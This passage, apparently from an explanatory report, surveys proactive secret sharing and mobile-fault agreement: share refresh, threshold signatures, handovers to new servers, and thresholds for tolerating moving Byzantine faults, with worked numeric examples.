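That line has the value 5 at x = 0, but server 3 learns nothing about the secret from this value. For each possible secret, exactly one line that equals zero at x = 3 would have changed it to 5, and all such lines were equally likely.

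The helpers may cheat here too, and the patent application describes a recovery that catches them. Each helper multiplies its share by a publicly known factor, chosen so that the products add up to the missing share. In the example, the products are 8 for server 1 and 9 for server 2, which add up to 6 modulo 11. Before sending their products, the two servers agree on a random number, say 5, which one adds and the other subtracts. Server 3 therefore receives 2 and 4, whose sum is still 6. It then checks 2⁶ against the public entry, 18. If the check fails, it tests each contribution separately against published powers and accuses whoever sent the wrong one. After a trial, the servers replace the cheating server and start again. Each failed attempt exposes at least one corrupt server, so helpers can spoil the recovery at most f times.

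### New keys for the servers themselves

Each server has a private key, which it uses to sign its messages and decrypt the values it receives. If these keys never changed, refreshing the shares would be pointless. Suppose a thief breaks into server 1 in one epoch and server 2 in the next, copies the share and private key from each, and has recorded the encrypted broadcasts of the refresh between them. The thief can use server 1's key to read the values 5 and 8 that servers 2 and 3 sent to server 1, and server 2's key to read the 4 that server 1 sent to server 2. Each value reveals a whole line, so the thief knows that the servers added 4x. The thief then updates server 1's old share from 10 to 3 and combines it with server 2's new share to recover the secret.

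Each update therefore starts with each server generating a new key pair, signing the new public key with its old private key, and broadcasting the signed key. The servers then find and restore any damaged shares before refreshing all the shares.

A thief who has left server 1 may still have its old private key, and could use it to sign a different public key and broadcast that in server 1's name. Server 1, now clean, also broadcasts a new key, so everyone receives two different announcements with valid signatures. An honest server signs only one new key per epoch, so either server 1 has broken the protocol or someone else has its old key. In both cases someone has compromised server 1 and the remedy is to reboot it, so the other servers don't need to determine which announcement is genuine.

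The thief could also send no announcement, but then it never learns the new key and loses its access. Or it could stay on server 1 and make sure that only its own announcement goes out, but then server 1 is still corrupt in the new epoch and counts toward the fault bound.

After a reboot, the server generates a new key pair, and the operators install the public key on the other servers. Herzberg and colleagues argue in the patent application that recovery can't be fully automatic against an attacker who can both erase a server's memory and send messages in its name, so someone has to restart the machine and reintroduce it to the others. The scheme depends on the operators to do this correctly, but they never see a secret.

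The thief's dilemma depends on both announcements reaching everyone. Canetti and colleagues consider a network in which the thief can block messages. The thief can then cut server 1 off and let only its own announcement through, so the other servers detect nothing wrong. Server 1 can't rely on asking them to confirm which key they received. While the thief was on server 1, it could have replaced the stored keys that server 1 uses to check the others' signatures, which would let it forge their confirmations. It can't forge the servers' joint certificate for a new key this way, because the key that checks the certificate is in read-only memory. A server that fails to get a certificate detects that something is wrong and raises an alert.

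### What the protocol assumes

The scheme works only if fewer than half of the servers are corrupt in any window. This leaves at least f + 1 honest servers, enough to reconstruct the secret and to outvote the others on the list of check values. The limit f also includes servers lost to crashes and power cuts, which Herzberg and colleagues count as the work of the attacker. With five servers and f = 2, if one server is down for maintenance, the system can tolerate only one break-in.

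Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, consider the case of a dishonest majority. If three of five servers are corrupt, the owner needs a polynomial of degree 3 to keep the secret from them, and reconstructing it takes four shares. The two honest servers then can't recover the secret unless two of the corrupt ones cooperate.

All servers must also start the refresh at the same time, so they need a common clock. In the patent application, the clock keeps correct time even on a server that the attacker controls, so it belongs to the trusted base along with the program. The broadcast channel delivers every message to everyone at once. The attacker can listen and add messages, but it can't alter or suppress an honest server's broadcast. The internet doesn't guarantee this, so later designs had to handle late messages. They also had to handle changing holders, because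 this protocol keeps the same set of servers throughout.

Like the 1991 protocol, this one also depends on reliable erasure and a secure initial setup.

### Signing without assembling the key

A stored document can stay in pieces until someone needs it, but a certification authority uses its signing key every day. If it reassembled the key on one machine each time, a thief could steal the key by breaking into that machine alone. A threshold signature scheme avoids this by having the servers sign jointly, without ever assembling the key in one place.

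Suppose the secret 7 is a signing key. The public key is 2⁷, which is 13 modulo 23. After the refresh, servers 1 and 2 hold the shares 3 and 10. A line's value at x = 0 is always twice its value at x = 1 minus its value at x = 2. Server 1 therefore doubles its share to get the partial key 6, and server 2 takes −10, which is 1 modulo 11. The partial keys add up to 7, but neither server shows its own to the other. To produce a Schnorr signature, a common type based on discrete logarithms, they proceed as follows:

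1. Each server picks a one-time random number, say 4 and 10. They publish 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹⁰ = 12, whose product is 8 modulo 23.
2. Both compute a hash, a short scrambled digest, of the message together with the number 8. Suppose the result is 2.
3. Each server multiplies its partial key by 2 and adds its one-time number. Server 1 gets 4 + 12 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11, and server 2 gets 10 + 2 = 12, which is 1.
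4. They add these results to get 6. The signature consists of the numbers 8 and 6.

Anyone can check it with the public key. The verifier computes 2⁶ = 18 and 8 × 13², which is also 18 modulo 23. (Practical versions need extra steps to stop a corrupt server from choosing its one-time number after seeing the others'.)

Another refresh would change the partial keys, but their sum would still be 7. The public key therefore stays the same, and nobody who relies on it needs to know about the refresh. But the signers must all use shares from the same epoch. If server 1 used its share from before the refresh and server 2 used its share from after it, the partial keys would add up to 10, and the signature would be invalid.

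Servers must delete their one-time numbers after use, just as they delete old shares. If server 1 kept the number 4 and a thief found it later, the thief could subtract it from server 1's published result, 5. The difference, 1, is twice the partial key, so the partial key is 6 and the share is 3. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies the refresh to ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and its servers also delete each one-time share after use.

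*Proactive public key and signature systems*, by Herzberg, Jakobsson and colleagues, develops such systems for Schnorr signatures, the US standard DSS and variants of the ElGamal scheme. The ElGamal version in the patent application produces longer signatures because each signer contributes its own pair of numbers. RSA, another widely used scheme, is harder to refresh. In the example, all servers can calculate modulo 11 because that number is public, but the corresponding number in RSA would reveal the private key. *Proactive RSA*, by Frankel, Gemmell and colleagues (1996), develops other techniques for RSA that tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the servers.

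Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, define what a refresh should guarantee for a signing key. An attacker should be able to forge a signature on a message only if, within a single epoch, it obtained from each of enough servers either the key share or a partial signature on that message. Partial signatures count because they can replace a stolen share. In the example, a thief who has server 1's share needs only server 2's partial signature on a message to forge a signature on it.

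Financial firms also need each signature to show who signed it, so that they can trace a rogue transaction. The simplest way is to attach a separate ordinary signature from each signer, but every signer then has a fixed public key, and a thief who copies the matching private key can use it indefinitely. Firms that hold digital assets for clients currently deal with this by regenerating all the keys and registering a new public key, but the cost limits how often they do it. One construction by Boneh and colleagues uses two levels of keys. The servers refresh their shares of a permanent key, whose public half never changes, and use it only to certify a new set of traceable keys in each epoch. Those keys sign the messages.

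Refreshing the key shares can't help once an attacker has obtained enough of them in one epoch. The attacker can then forge signatures forever, because the public key stays the same and a verifier can't tell which epoch a signature comes from. The owner's only remedy is to replace the public key and persuade everyone who relies on it to stop accepting the old one.

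## How are shares renewed when the holders change or messages have no time limit?

Herzberg and colleagues' share refresh relies on a common clock, timely broadcasts and a fixed set of servers, but an operator will probably replace most of the machines over ten years.

*Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, Schultz's 2007 master's thesis at MIT, drops these assumptions. Its network is asynchronous, meaning a message may take any amount of time to arrive. To cover the worst case, Schultz lets the attacker read every message and decide when, if ever, to deliver it.

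### What a missing clock breaks

In the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, an accused server must defend itself, and the others conclude that it misbehaved if they receive no reply. In an asynchronous network, they can't tell an honest server whose defence is delayed from a misbehaving server that stays silent. Any deadline may cause them to reject honest servers, but without a deadline they may wait forever.

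The servers must therefore be able to finish a refresh without hearing from f of them, which requires 3f + 1 servers, as in replicated services. At least f + 1 of the 2f + 1 servers that answer are honest, and f + 1 is the minimum needed to reconstruct the secret.

Slow messages will also make honest servers miss refreshes, so restoring lost shares becomes routine work.

Epochs no longer have a fixed length, because servers finish a refresh at different times. Schultz defines an epoch separately for each server. A server is in epoch 5 as long as it holds any share or key from that epoch. The attacker may corrupt at most f of the epoch's servers before they leave it. A break-in after a server has erased those shares and keys doesn't count towards the limit, because nothing from epoch 5 is left to steal.

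But one server may still be in epoch 5 after the others have left, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose there are four servers and f = 1. In what Schultz calls an isolation attack, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. During epoch 5, it breaks into server 1 and copies the share. It also floods server 4 with traffic so that no messages get through.
2. The other servers hand the secret over to a new group without server 4. Servers 2 and 3 erase their shares.
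3. The attacker breaks into server 2, which the limit for epoch 5 now allows.
4. It reconnects server 4, but only to servers 1 and 2, which act as if epoch 5 had never ended. Three servers are enough to run a handover, and the attacker makes sure it knows all the random values that disguise the shares. Server 4 sends out its share in this disguise, and the attacker removes it.

The attacker now has two shares from epoch 5, which is enough to compute the secret.

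Some earlier work rules this attack out by defining an epoch as lasting until the last honest server has left it, so the break-in at server 2 would exceed the limit. Schultz objects that an attacker can then prolong the epoch for everyone by blocking a single server. His solution is forward-secure signatures. At the end of each epoch, a server changes its signing key into one that can't sign messages for earlier epochs. An attacker who breaks into server 2 later can't pose as a member of epoch 5, so server 4 ignores the attacker's messages. The attacker could still break into server 4, but that would be a second corruption in epoch 5.

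### Two early asynchronous protocols

*Asynchronous Verifiable Secret Sharing and Proactive Cryptosystems* (Cachin, Kursawe, Lysyanskaya and Strobl, 2002) makes lost shares easier to restore by using a polynomial in two variables. For example, 7 + 3x + 5y + 2xy, modulo 11, equals the secret 7 when x and y are both 0. Each server holds two lines, one with its own number in place of x and the other with its own number in place of y.

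Suppose server 4 has missed its share. Server 1's line for y = 1 is 1 + 5x, so it sends server 4 the value at x = 4, which is 10. Server 2's line for y = 2 is 6 + 7x, so it sends the value 1. Both values lie on server 4's line for x = 4, so that line must be 8 + 2y. Server 4 restores its other line in the same way. Servers 1 and 2 don't need to disguise the values they send, because these are already part of server 4's share.

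According to Schultz, the protocol makes every server send a large amount of data to every other server even when nothing goes wrong, and the set of servers can't change. Hemenway Falk and colleagues list it among the protocols that assume secure channels. They add that asynchronous protocols of this kind allow any delay within an epoch but still assume that the servers move from one epoch to the next in step.

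In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and van Renesse (2005) split the secret into random strings instead of using polynomials. Combining the strings with bitwise exclusive-or reproduces the secret. Reconstruction needs a complete set of strings, so the servers hold many strings, distributed so that any f + 1 servers have a complete set between them and no f servers do. The amount of data grows exponentially with the number of servers.

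Schultz cites measurements from Chen's 2004 implementation of APSS, in which a refresh used 47 kB of traffic for f = 1, 3.4 MB for f = 2 and 220 MB for f = 3. Each increase of f by one multiplied the traffic by roughly 70. Schultz also cites an estimate that realistic failure rates require f to be at least 6. If traffic kept growing at the same rate, a refresh would then use tens of terabytes. APSS also assumes that every message eventually arrives, and it defines an epoch in the way that lets one blocked server prolong it.

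### Handing a secret to new servers

Schultz argues that a repaired server is effectively a new server, because it needs new keys after a break-in and the other servers identify it only by its keys. The system may as well let operators move the shares to different machines, then. Operators may also want to change f, for example by raising it when someone discovers a vulnerability in Windows and lowering it again after the patch.

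If each old server refreshed its share and sent the result to its successor, an attacker could learn the secret, because both groups would see the new shares and the attacker may control f servers in each group. In the running example, the refreshed shares are 3, 10 and 6. An attacker who controls old server 2 and new server 3 sees 10 and 6, and the line through the two corresponding points gives the secret.

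Desmedt and Jajodia proposed a better method in 1997, in which each old server shares out its own share. *Pivot* uses a version of it. Suppose old servers 1 and 2, with the shares 3 and 10, hand the secret 7 to new servers A, B and C:

1. Each old server multiplies its share by a public weight, chosen so that the results add up to the secret. As in the signing example, the weights are 2 and −1, so the weighted shares are 6 and 1.
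2. Each old server treats its weighted share as a secret and shares it among the new servers. Server 1 picks the line 6 + 2x and server 2 picks 1 + 4x.
3. Each new server adds the values it receives.
4. The old servers erase their shares and the lines they picked.

| | A (x = 1) | B (x = 2) | C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from server 1's line, 6 + 2x | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Value from server 2's line, 1 + 4x | 5 | 9 | 2 |
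| New share | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 6x, so the secret is still 7. An attacker who controls old server 1 and new server A knows the weighted share 6 but only one point on server 2's line, the value 5 at x = 1. For every possible weighted share of server 2, exactly one slope gives a line through that point, so the attacker learns nothing about the secret.

To change f, the old servers only have to pick polynomials of a different degree. With degree 2 instead of 1, recovering the secret takes three of the new shares. Hemenway Falk and colleagues explain that if the old and new groups have no members in common, a server corrupted during the handover no longer counts towards two epochs, because no server holds both an old share and a new one.

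### Tying each dealing to the old share

Suppose server 2 is corrupt and deals 3 + 4x instead of 1 + 4x. The new shares become 4, 10 and 5, which all lie on the line 9 + 6x. If the new servers check only that each dealer gave them points on a line, they find nothing wrong. But the secret is now 9, and once the old servers have erased their shares, the real key is lost, even though server 2 could not have learned it alone.

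The new servers therefore need proof that each line starts at the dealer's real weighted share. In the running example, the servers keep a public list of 2 raised to each share, modulo 23, and server 2's entry is 12. Server 2's weight is −1, so 2 raised to the start of its line must equal the inverse of 12 modulo 23. That inverse is 2, because 12 × 2 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. An honest server 2 publishes 2¹ = 2. If it used the false line 3 + 4x, it would have to publish 2³ = 8, which the new servers would reject. If it published 2 but sent values from the false line, those values would fail Feldman's check.

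Desmedt and Jajodia's scheme had no such proof. Wong, Wang and Wing added verification in 2002, but Schultz found two weaknesses in their protocol. All the new servers have to stay honest during the handover, and the new servers can't tell which old server cheated, so they have to keep trying different groups of old servers. If three of ten old servers cheat, only 35 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no cheat.

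### Schultz's handover

Schultz uses the methods of Herzberg and colleagues for refreshing shares and for restoring lost ones, but combines them in one step. Let P be the old polynomial. The old servers jointly generate a random polynomial Q that is zero at x = 0. For each new server k, they also generate a random polynomial Rₖ that is zero at k's position. Old server i then sends new server k the value

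P(i) + Q(i) + Rₖ(i).

From f + 1 such values, server k works out the polynomial P + Q + Rₖ and evaluates it at its own position. Since Rₖ is zero there, the result is its new share, P(k) + Q(k). Rₖ hides the values of P + Q at all other positions from server k.

This works only if old and new servers have different position numbers. Otherwise, an old server at position k would receive the value of Q + Rₖ at k, where Rₖ is zero, so it could compute the new server's share at that position. An attacker on the old server could combine this share with f shares stolen from the new group and recover the secret.

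The old servers also have to agree on which random polynomials to use, though the new servers don't have to agree on anything. Each old server proposes a set, and the others check the proposals with Feldman's method. A coordinator collects the proposals and the servers' votes on them, and the group then agrees on more than f proposals, each approved by at least 2f + 1 servers. At least one comes from an honest server, which is enough to make the sums unpredictable. If the coordinator stalls, the others replace it and allow more time for the next attempt.

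Delays can't expose the secret as long as the attacker stays within f corruptions per epoch, but they can stop the handover from finishing. Schultz assumes that delays don't keep growing exponentially, and some such assumption is unavoidable in an asynchronous network.

Schultz leaves the length of the epochs to the operator. If the chance of more than three failures in 24 hours is acceptably small, the operator can set f = 3 and start a handover every 12 hours, so that it will probably finish before the old group has served a full day. He defends this plan by noting that widespread network outages tend to be short. That is reasonable for accidental outages, but it may not apply to those an attacker causes on purpose.

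### What a refresh costs

Schultz calculates that his protocol sends n⁴ bytes in total, up to a constant factor, or n³ per server. Most of this traffic comes from the proposals, since every server sends every other server a long table of encrypted values and commitments. Hemenway Falk and colleagues list a later version of the protocol at only n per server. They may be counting something other than bytes, because Schultz's thesis doesn't support a figure that low.

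CHURP, which Maram and colleagues published in 2019, is designed for committees that change from one epoch to the next. Like the protocol of Cachin and colleagues, it uses polynomials in two variables. It tolerates corruption of almost half the servers, but it needs a time limit on messages. Hemenway Falk and colleagues compare its cost with that of other protocols, including two of their own:

| Protocol | Works without a time limit on messages | Servers needed for f corruptions | Communication per server |
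|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues | no | 2f + 1 | n |
| CHURP | no | 2f + 1 | n² |
| Cachin and colleagues | yes | 3f + 1 | n³ |
| APSS | yes | 3f + 1 | exponential in n |
| Hemenway Falk and colleagues, privacy only | no | slightly more than f | constant |
| Hemenway Falk and colleagues, privacy and robustness | no | slightly more than 2f² | constant |

"Privacy" here means that the attacker can't learn the secret, and "robustness" means that the attacker can't change or destroy it. The low overhead seems less impressive when these two guarantees are considered separately.

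In the privacy-only protocol, the shares add up to the secret. In each epoch, every server splits its share into random pieces, sends one to each of a fixed number of neighbours, and adds up the pieces it receives to get its new share. The secret stays hidden if there is a chain of servers, one per epoch, in which each server is honest during its epoch and passes a piece to the next. If the secret were larger by 3, every share and piece along this chain could also be larger by 3, and the attacker would see no difference. A well-connected network guarantees such a chain. With 40 per cent of the servers corrupt, 22 neighbours per server are enough. But reconstruction needs every share, so a server that crashes before passing on its pieces destroys the secret.

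The robustness-only protocol keeps nothing secret. Every server holds the whole value, sends copies to its neighbours, and adopts whichever value most of them send. Corrupt neighbours may outvote honest ones at some servers, so the protocol guarantees only that most servers hold the right value. If 10 per cent of servers are corrupt, each server needs 88 neighbours.

Hemenway Falk and colleagues arrange the servers in a grid to get both privacy and robustness. Servers in the same row hold the same share, and the rows follow the privacy-only protocol. The columns follow the robustness-only protocol, so a row keeps its share even if some of its servers send false values. A single corrupt server can reveal its row's share and spoil its column.

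If 10,000 servers form a 100 by 100 grid and 10 per cent of the rows and columns may be corrupt, each server needs 6 × 88 = 528 neighbours instead of 9,999. But the system tolerates only ten corrupt servers in an epoch, while the synchronous protocol of Herzberg and colleagues would tolerate 4,999. Epochs would have to be much shorter to make up for the difference.

### When most of the holders are corrupt

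The privacy-only protocol also works when most servers are corrupt. It tolerates 50 per cent of servers being corrupt with 36 neighbours per server, and 70 per cent with 129.

No threshold scheme can add robustness at that level. As in the case Dolev and colleagues studied, if the threshold is high enough to keep the secret from the corrupt servers, the honest servers need the corrupt ones to cooperate, so designers must give up either secrecy or robustness.

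A 2020 scheme by Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux goes further by refreshing many secrets together. According to figures from Hemenway Falk and colleagues, a batch of 16 secrets needs only five honest servers, so 95 out of 100 could be corrupt. But if 95 shares reveal nothing, reconstruction takes at least 96, so the five honest servers would need shares from at least 91 corrupt ones.

### Threshold keys in 2026

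*Pivot* is for services that compute an oblivious pseudorandom function. The client obtains a scrambled version of its input that depends on the server's secret key, without revealing the input to the server or learning the key. A private lookup service can encrypt its database with these scrambled values, so replacing the key would mean encrypting the whole database again. Pivot's handover changes the servers and the threshold but not the key, so the database remains valid.

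In Pivot, the client disguises its input and f + 1 servers process it one after another, each applying its weighted share to the previous server's result. The client then removes the disguise. The servers agree on a certificate for each epoch before using its shares, and every request belongs to one certificate, so a server that is an epoch behind can't spoil an answer by mixing in an old share.

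A server must also prove that it used its certified share. The certificate and the computation involve different mathematical objects, so with separate proofs a server could show that it knows its share and that it applied some number to the request, even if the two numbers differed. Pivot therefore requires a single proof that covers both statements and shows that the numbers match.

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* splits ML-DSA signing keys. The signatures are the standard 3.3 KB, and existing software can verify them. When any three of five servers can sign, a signature takes 5.8 milliseconds with a coordinator inside trusted hardware and about 22 milliseconds without one. Only about 21 to 45 per cent of attempts succeed, and these times include the failed ones.

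One version is for people who have to approve each signature. They prepare their one-time numbers in advance and can respond at any point within a window of, say, five minutes, so they don't have to be online at the same time. This version requires two designated servers to do part of the computation, and at least one of them must be honest.

The largest configuration tested requires 32 of 45 servers to produce a signature. An attacker with 31 shares can't forge one, but nobody can sign if 14 servers are down or refuse to take part.

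The scheme can refresh shares, but a trusted dealer creates the first ones, and anyone who breaks into the dealer at that stage gets the whole key. The main security proofs for the complete signing protocols also assume a static attacker. Security against an adaptive attacker is still an open problem for this type of signature.

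## Can computers reach agreement while the faults move between them?

Secret sharing protects a value that the machines already hold. The machines in a replicated service also have to agree on new values, such as which request comes next, while an attacker moves among them. A system of 3f + 1 machines can tolerate f static faults, but when the faults move, the number of machines needed depends on what a machine does just after the attacker leaves it.

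A machine that the attacker has left runs its correct program again from read-only memory, but the attacker may have overwritten its data. Suppose every machine holds the value 1. In round 1, the attacker changes machine A's stored value to 0, then moves to machine B. In round 2, B sends a false report because the attacker controls it, and A reports 0 because its stored value is still corrupted. With f moving faults, a single round can contain f machines under the attacker's control and f others running the correct program on corrupted data.

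If a misled machine can do as much harm as a faulty one, the round has 2f faults, and the static rule n > 3f becomes n > 6f. The number of faults stays within 2f as long as n is large enough, because a misled machine receives messages from the others during the round and can correct its memory before the next one.

### What a vacated machine knows and sends

Four models differ in how much harm a machine can do in the round after the attacker leaves it. *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement* (Bonnet, Défago and colleagues, 2014) compares them and introduces the fourth.

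*Reaching (and Maintaining) Agreement in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (Garay, 1994) lets the attacker move between rounds but assumes that a machine can detect that it was infected once the attacker has left. The machine can therefore stay silent for one round and rebuild its data from what the others send. Garay's algorithm needed n > 6f, and Banu and colleagues later lowered this to n > 4f.

*Optimal Resiliency against Mobile Faults* (Buhrman, Garay and Hoepman, 1995) models faults that travel with the protocol's own messages, as a virus might. The attacker leaves a machine just after that machine has sent its messages. The machine then receives the others' messages and repairs its data before it has to send again, so a machine the attacker has left never sends messages based on corrupted data.

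Sasaki and colleagues (2013) assume instead that a vacated machine doesn't know it was infected and that the attacker may have left messages in its outgoing queue. The machine sends these messages in the next round, possibly a different one to each recipient, so it acts as faulty for one extra round.

Bonnet and colleagues consider Garay's model biased towards the machines and Sasaki and colleagues' model biased towards the attacker. In their own model, a machine that the attacker has left doesn't know that it was infected, but it writes its own messages. These may be wrong because its data are wrong, but it sends the same ones to every recipient.

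| Model | Does a vacated machine know? | What it sends in the next round | When faults move | Enough machines | Too few machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman and colleagues | yes | correct messages, since it has already recovered | with messages | 3f + 1 | 3f |
| Garay | yes | nothing | between rounds | 4f + 1 | 3f (4f is open) |
| Bonnet and colleagues | no | one message, possibly wrong, to everyone | between rounds | 5f + 1 | 5f |
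| Sasaki and colleagues | no | anything the attacker left in its queue | between rounds | 6f + 1 | 6f |

To tolerate three moving faults, a service therefore needs 10, 13, 16 or 19 machines, depending on the model.

### Where the multiples of f come from

Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, derive all four numbers from one older rule. They study an easier problem, in which machines start with numbers, such as temperature readings, and only have to end up within a small margin of one another. In each round, a machine discards extreme values and averages some of the rest. Such algorithms work if

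n > 3a + 2s + b,

where a machines may send different values to different recipients, s machines send everyone the same wrong value, and b machines have visibly failed.

The weights match the results for static faults. A visibly silent machine adds one to the number of machines needed. A machine that sends everyone the same wrong value adds two, because a correct machine is needed to cancel it, as in a simple vote with 2f + 1 replicas. A machine that sends conflicting values adds three, as in the 3f + 1 rule.

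In all four models, the f machines under the attacker's control contribute 3f to the total. The f machines the attacker has just left add another f in Garay's model, where they are silent, for a total of 4f. They add 2f in the model of Bonnet and colleagues, for a total of 5f, and 3f in that of Sasaki and colleagues, for a total of 6f. In the model of Buhrman and colleagues, no misled machine ever sends anything, so the total stays at 3f.

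For exact agreement, Bonnet and colleagues prove separately that five machines can't tolerate one moving fault in their model. They compare three situations:

1. Machines C, D and E start with 0. The attacker alternates between A and B, and makes each of them act like an honest machine that started with 1. When it leaves, it sets the machine's memory so that the act continues for the next round. All the machines that were correct at the start have the value 0, so C and D must decide 0.
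2. Machines A, B and E start with 1. The attacker alternates between C and D, and makes them act like honest machines that started with 0. Now A and B must decide 1.
3. Machines A and B start with 1, and C and D start with 0. The attacker stays on E. It sends C and D the messages E would send in the first situation, and A and B the messages E would send in the second.

In the third situation, C and D receive exactly what they receive in the first, so they decide 0. A and B receive what they receive in the second, so they decide 1. All four are honest, yet they disagree. The argument works because one attacker can keep two machines sending false messages by visiting them in turn.

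### The gap in Garay's model

In Garay's model, the exact threshold is less certain. A mobile attacker can choose to stay put, as a static one does, so agreement needs at least 3f + 1 machines. An algorithm by Banu and colleagues works with 4f + 1. Bonnet and colleagues described this gap as an open question, but Pan and Potop-Butucaru write in *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World* that earlier work has shown 4f + 1 to be necessary.

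The proof by Bonomi and colleagues that 4f machines are too few is for approximate agreement, and it compares only what machines receive within one round. *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (2017) gives an algorithm for the same model that needs only 7f/2 + 1 machines, with 7f/2 rounded up. For ten faults, that is 36 machines instead of the 41 required by the earlier bound. Machines running the later algorithm use what they remember from previous rounds, which probably explains the conflict. If the algorithm is correct, the 4f bound doesn't apply to every algorithm for approximate agreement, and the bound is weak evidence about exact agreement.

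Garay assumes that a machine can detect that it was infected. Bonnet and colleagues found no justification for this assumption and call such detection miraculous. They seem right about an attacker who leaves quietly. But a machine that operators restart on a schedule can detect the restart and treat its data as suspect, whether or not anyone had broken in. Scheduled recovery makes Garay's assumption more plausible, provided that the attacker leaves only when a restart forces it out.

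Trusted hardware can lower the thresholds further. Pan and Potop-Butucaru give each machine a counter that the attacker can't alter. The counter stamps every message with a certificate and the next unused number, so a machine can't send conflicting messages without being caught. The thresholds fall from 4f + 1 to 3f + 1 in Garay's model and from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 in Buhrman and colleagues' model. The older rule would give the same numbers, because a controlled machine now counts twice instead of three times.

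### Incomplete networks and broadcasts

All these thresholds assume that every machine can send messages directly to every other. In a sparser network, the attacker can also control the machines that relay messages, so agreement also depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of machines whose removal would split it. With static faults, the connectivity must be above 2f. Sasaki and colleagues show that it must be above 4f in their model, which is again consistent with counting each moving fault twice.

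A connectivity just above 4f may not be enough in every network. *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017) gives a condition that guarantees agreement in any network with more than 6f machines. The condition requires a connectivity near 5f when the network has just over 6f machines, and never more than 10f. For example, a connectivity of 8 satisfies the condition for twelve machines with one moving fault.

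Moving faults also make it harder to deliver one sender's message consistently to every machine. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2023) show in *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* that two standard versions of this problem cannot be solved even in one of the most restricted models of moving faults. One version becomes solvable if each machine has an oracle that informs it about its own failures, but only when n > 5f.

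In the proof that 5f machines are too few, the f faults alternate between two groups of f machines. The first group sends false messages and the second sends none, so the remaining machines face f lying machines and f crashed ones at once. An earlier result for static faults shows that broadcast among n machines, of which f lie and t crash, requires n > 3f + 2t, or n > 5f when t equals f.

### Why a decision has to be maintained

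An honest machine that has reached a decision can store it and stop if the faults are static. But if the faults move, the attacker can later take over that machine and overwrite the decision. If the machines have stopped exchanging messages, the attacker can do this to each one in turn until no copy of the decision is left.

In the algorithm by Bonnet and colleagues, the machines therefore repeat a maintaining round forever. Each one sends its decision to all the others and adopts whatever value it receives at least n − 2f times. With six machines and one moving fault, that threshold is four. In any round, one machine is faulty and another may be misled, which leaves at least four correct machines. Their votes are enough for the misled machine to recover the decision, while a false value can get at most two votes.

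A single missed round is enough to break this. If the attacker moves from A to B and then to C while the machines skip one exchange, the memories of A and B are wrong and C is faulty. Only three machines send the right value, so no machine receives it four times.

Before the maintaining rounds, the machines have to reach a decision. This takes n phases of three rounds, and a different machine is the coordinator in each phase:

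1. The machines exchange their current values. Each keeps a value only if at least n − 2f machines sent it, and otherwise has no value for now.
2. They exchange the values they kept and record who sent what.
3. They exchange these records. If the records show that more than 3f machines support one value, a machine adopts it. Otherwise, it adopts a value that appears more than 2f times in the coordinator's record, or 0 if there is none.

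The first round guarantees that no two honest machines keep different values. If two did, each value would need four senders. With only six machines, at least two would have to send different values to different recipients, and only the one faulty machine can do that. In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, the misled machine could do it too, so six machines would not be enough.

If the coordinator stays uncorrupted throughout its phase, all honest machines end the phase with the same value, and later phases don't change it. Until all 3n rounds are over, the honest machines mark themselves as undecided at the end of every round, in case the attacker has planted a false decision in a machine's memory. The algorithm by Sasaki and colleagues uses a looser definition of agreement, which allows a machine to hold a wrong decision for a limited number of rounds.

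Bonnet and colleagues also have to assume that at least one machine stays uncorrupted for all 3n rounds, because otherwise the attacker could infect each coordinator in turn. With six machines, that is 18 rounds, while an attacker who moves every round can visit them all in six. Bonnet and colleagues conclude from a 1989 result by Santoro and Widmayer that any deterministic agreement algorithm needs some machine to stay uncorrupted for a number of rounds proportional to n.

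How much this matters depends on the attack. With 100 machines and rounds of a tenth of a second, 3n rounds take 30 seconds. Few intruders could break into 100 machines in that time, but someone who floods machines with traffic can change targets almost instantly. A service would also have to wait 30 seconds for each decision.

### Crashes that move

An attacker can prevent agreement without corrupting any data. The same work by Santoro and Widmayer showed that a single crash moving between machines can keep a deterministic protocol running forever, even if messages arrive on time. *Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness to avoid this, in a model with milder moving faults.

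Their attacker can cause two kinds of fault. A Byzantine corruption is permanent and reveals the replica's memory and keys. A crash silences a replica for a time but leaves its memory intact and secret. Incoming messages wait for the replica, and it continues where it stopped. The attacker can crash at most c replicas at once and can move the crashes immediately, although each crash counts against the limit for a short time after the replica recovers. Crashes and corruptions together can't exceed f. Because a crash leaves no false data behind, there are no misled machines, and 3f + 1 replicas are enough.

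The protocol proceeds in attempts called views. Each view lasts 3Δ, where Δ is the longest time a message takes once the network is working normally. In many similar protocols, one publicly known leader proposes the next block of requests in each view. An attacker with a single moving crash can then silence every leader in turn, and no view ever succeeds. Abraham and colleagues instead use c + 1 leaders per view:

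1. Each leader broadcasts a proposal.
2. After Δ, every replica votes for the whole set of proposals it has received, and attaches its share of a random value.
3. Any 2f + 1 shares reveal the random value, which ranks the leaders. Each vote now counts for the highest-ranked proposal in its set.
4. If 2f + 1 votes count for the same proposal, the replicas hold a second vote to make it final.

The attacker can interrupt c broadcasts, so at least one leader completes its own. The attacker must choose its targets before the leaders are ranked, so that leader has at least a 1/(c + 1) chance of ranking first. If it does, the view succeeds. With one moving crash and two leaders, each view has at least a one-half chance of success. A decision therefore takes at most 6Δ on average, and the probability that ten views in a row fail is below one in a thousand.

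If the attacker knew the ranking in advance, it could split the votes. In a system of four replicas where three must agree, it could crash the top-ranked leader mid-broadcast, when only that leader and one other replica have the proposal, then let the leader recover in time to vote. The proposals from the first- and second-ranked leaders would then get two votes each, so neither would reach three. With a hidden ranking, the leader that didn't crash ranks first half the time, and its proposal then gets all four votes.

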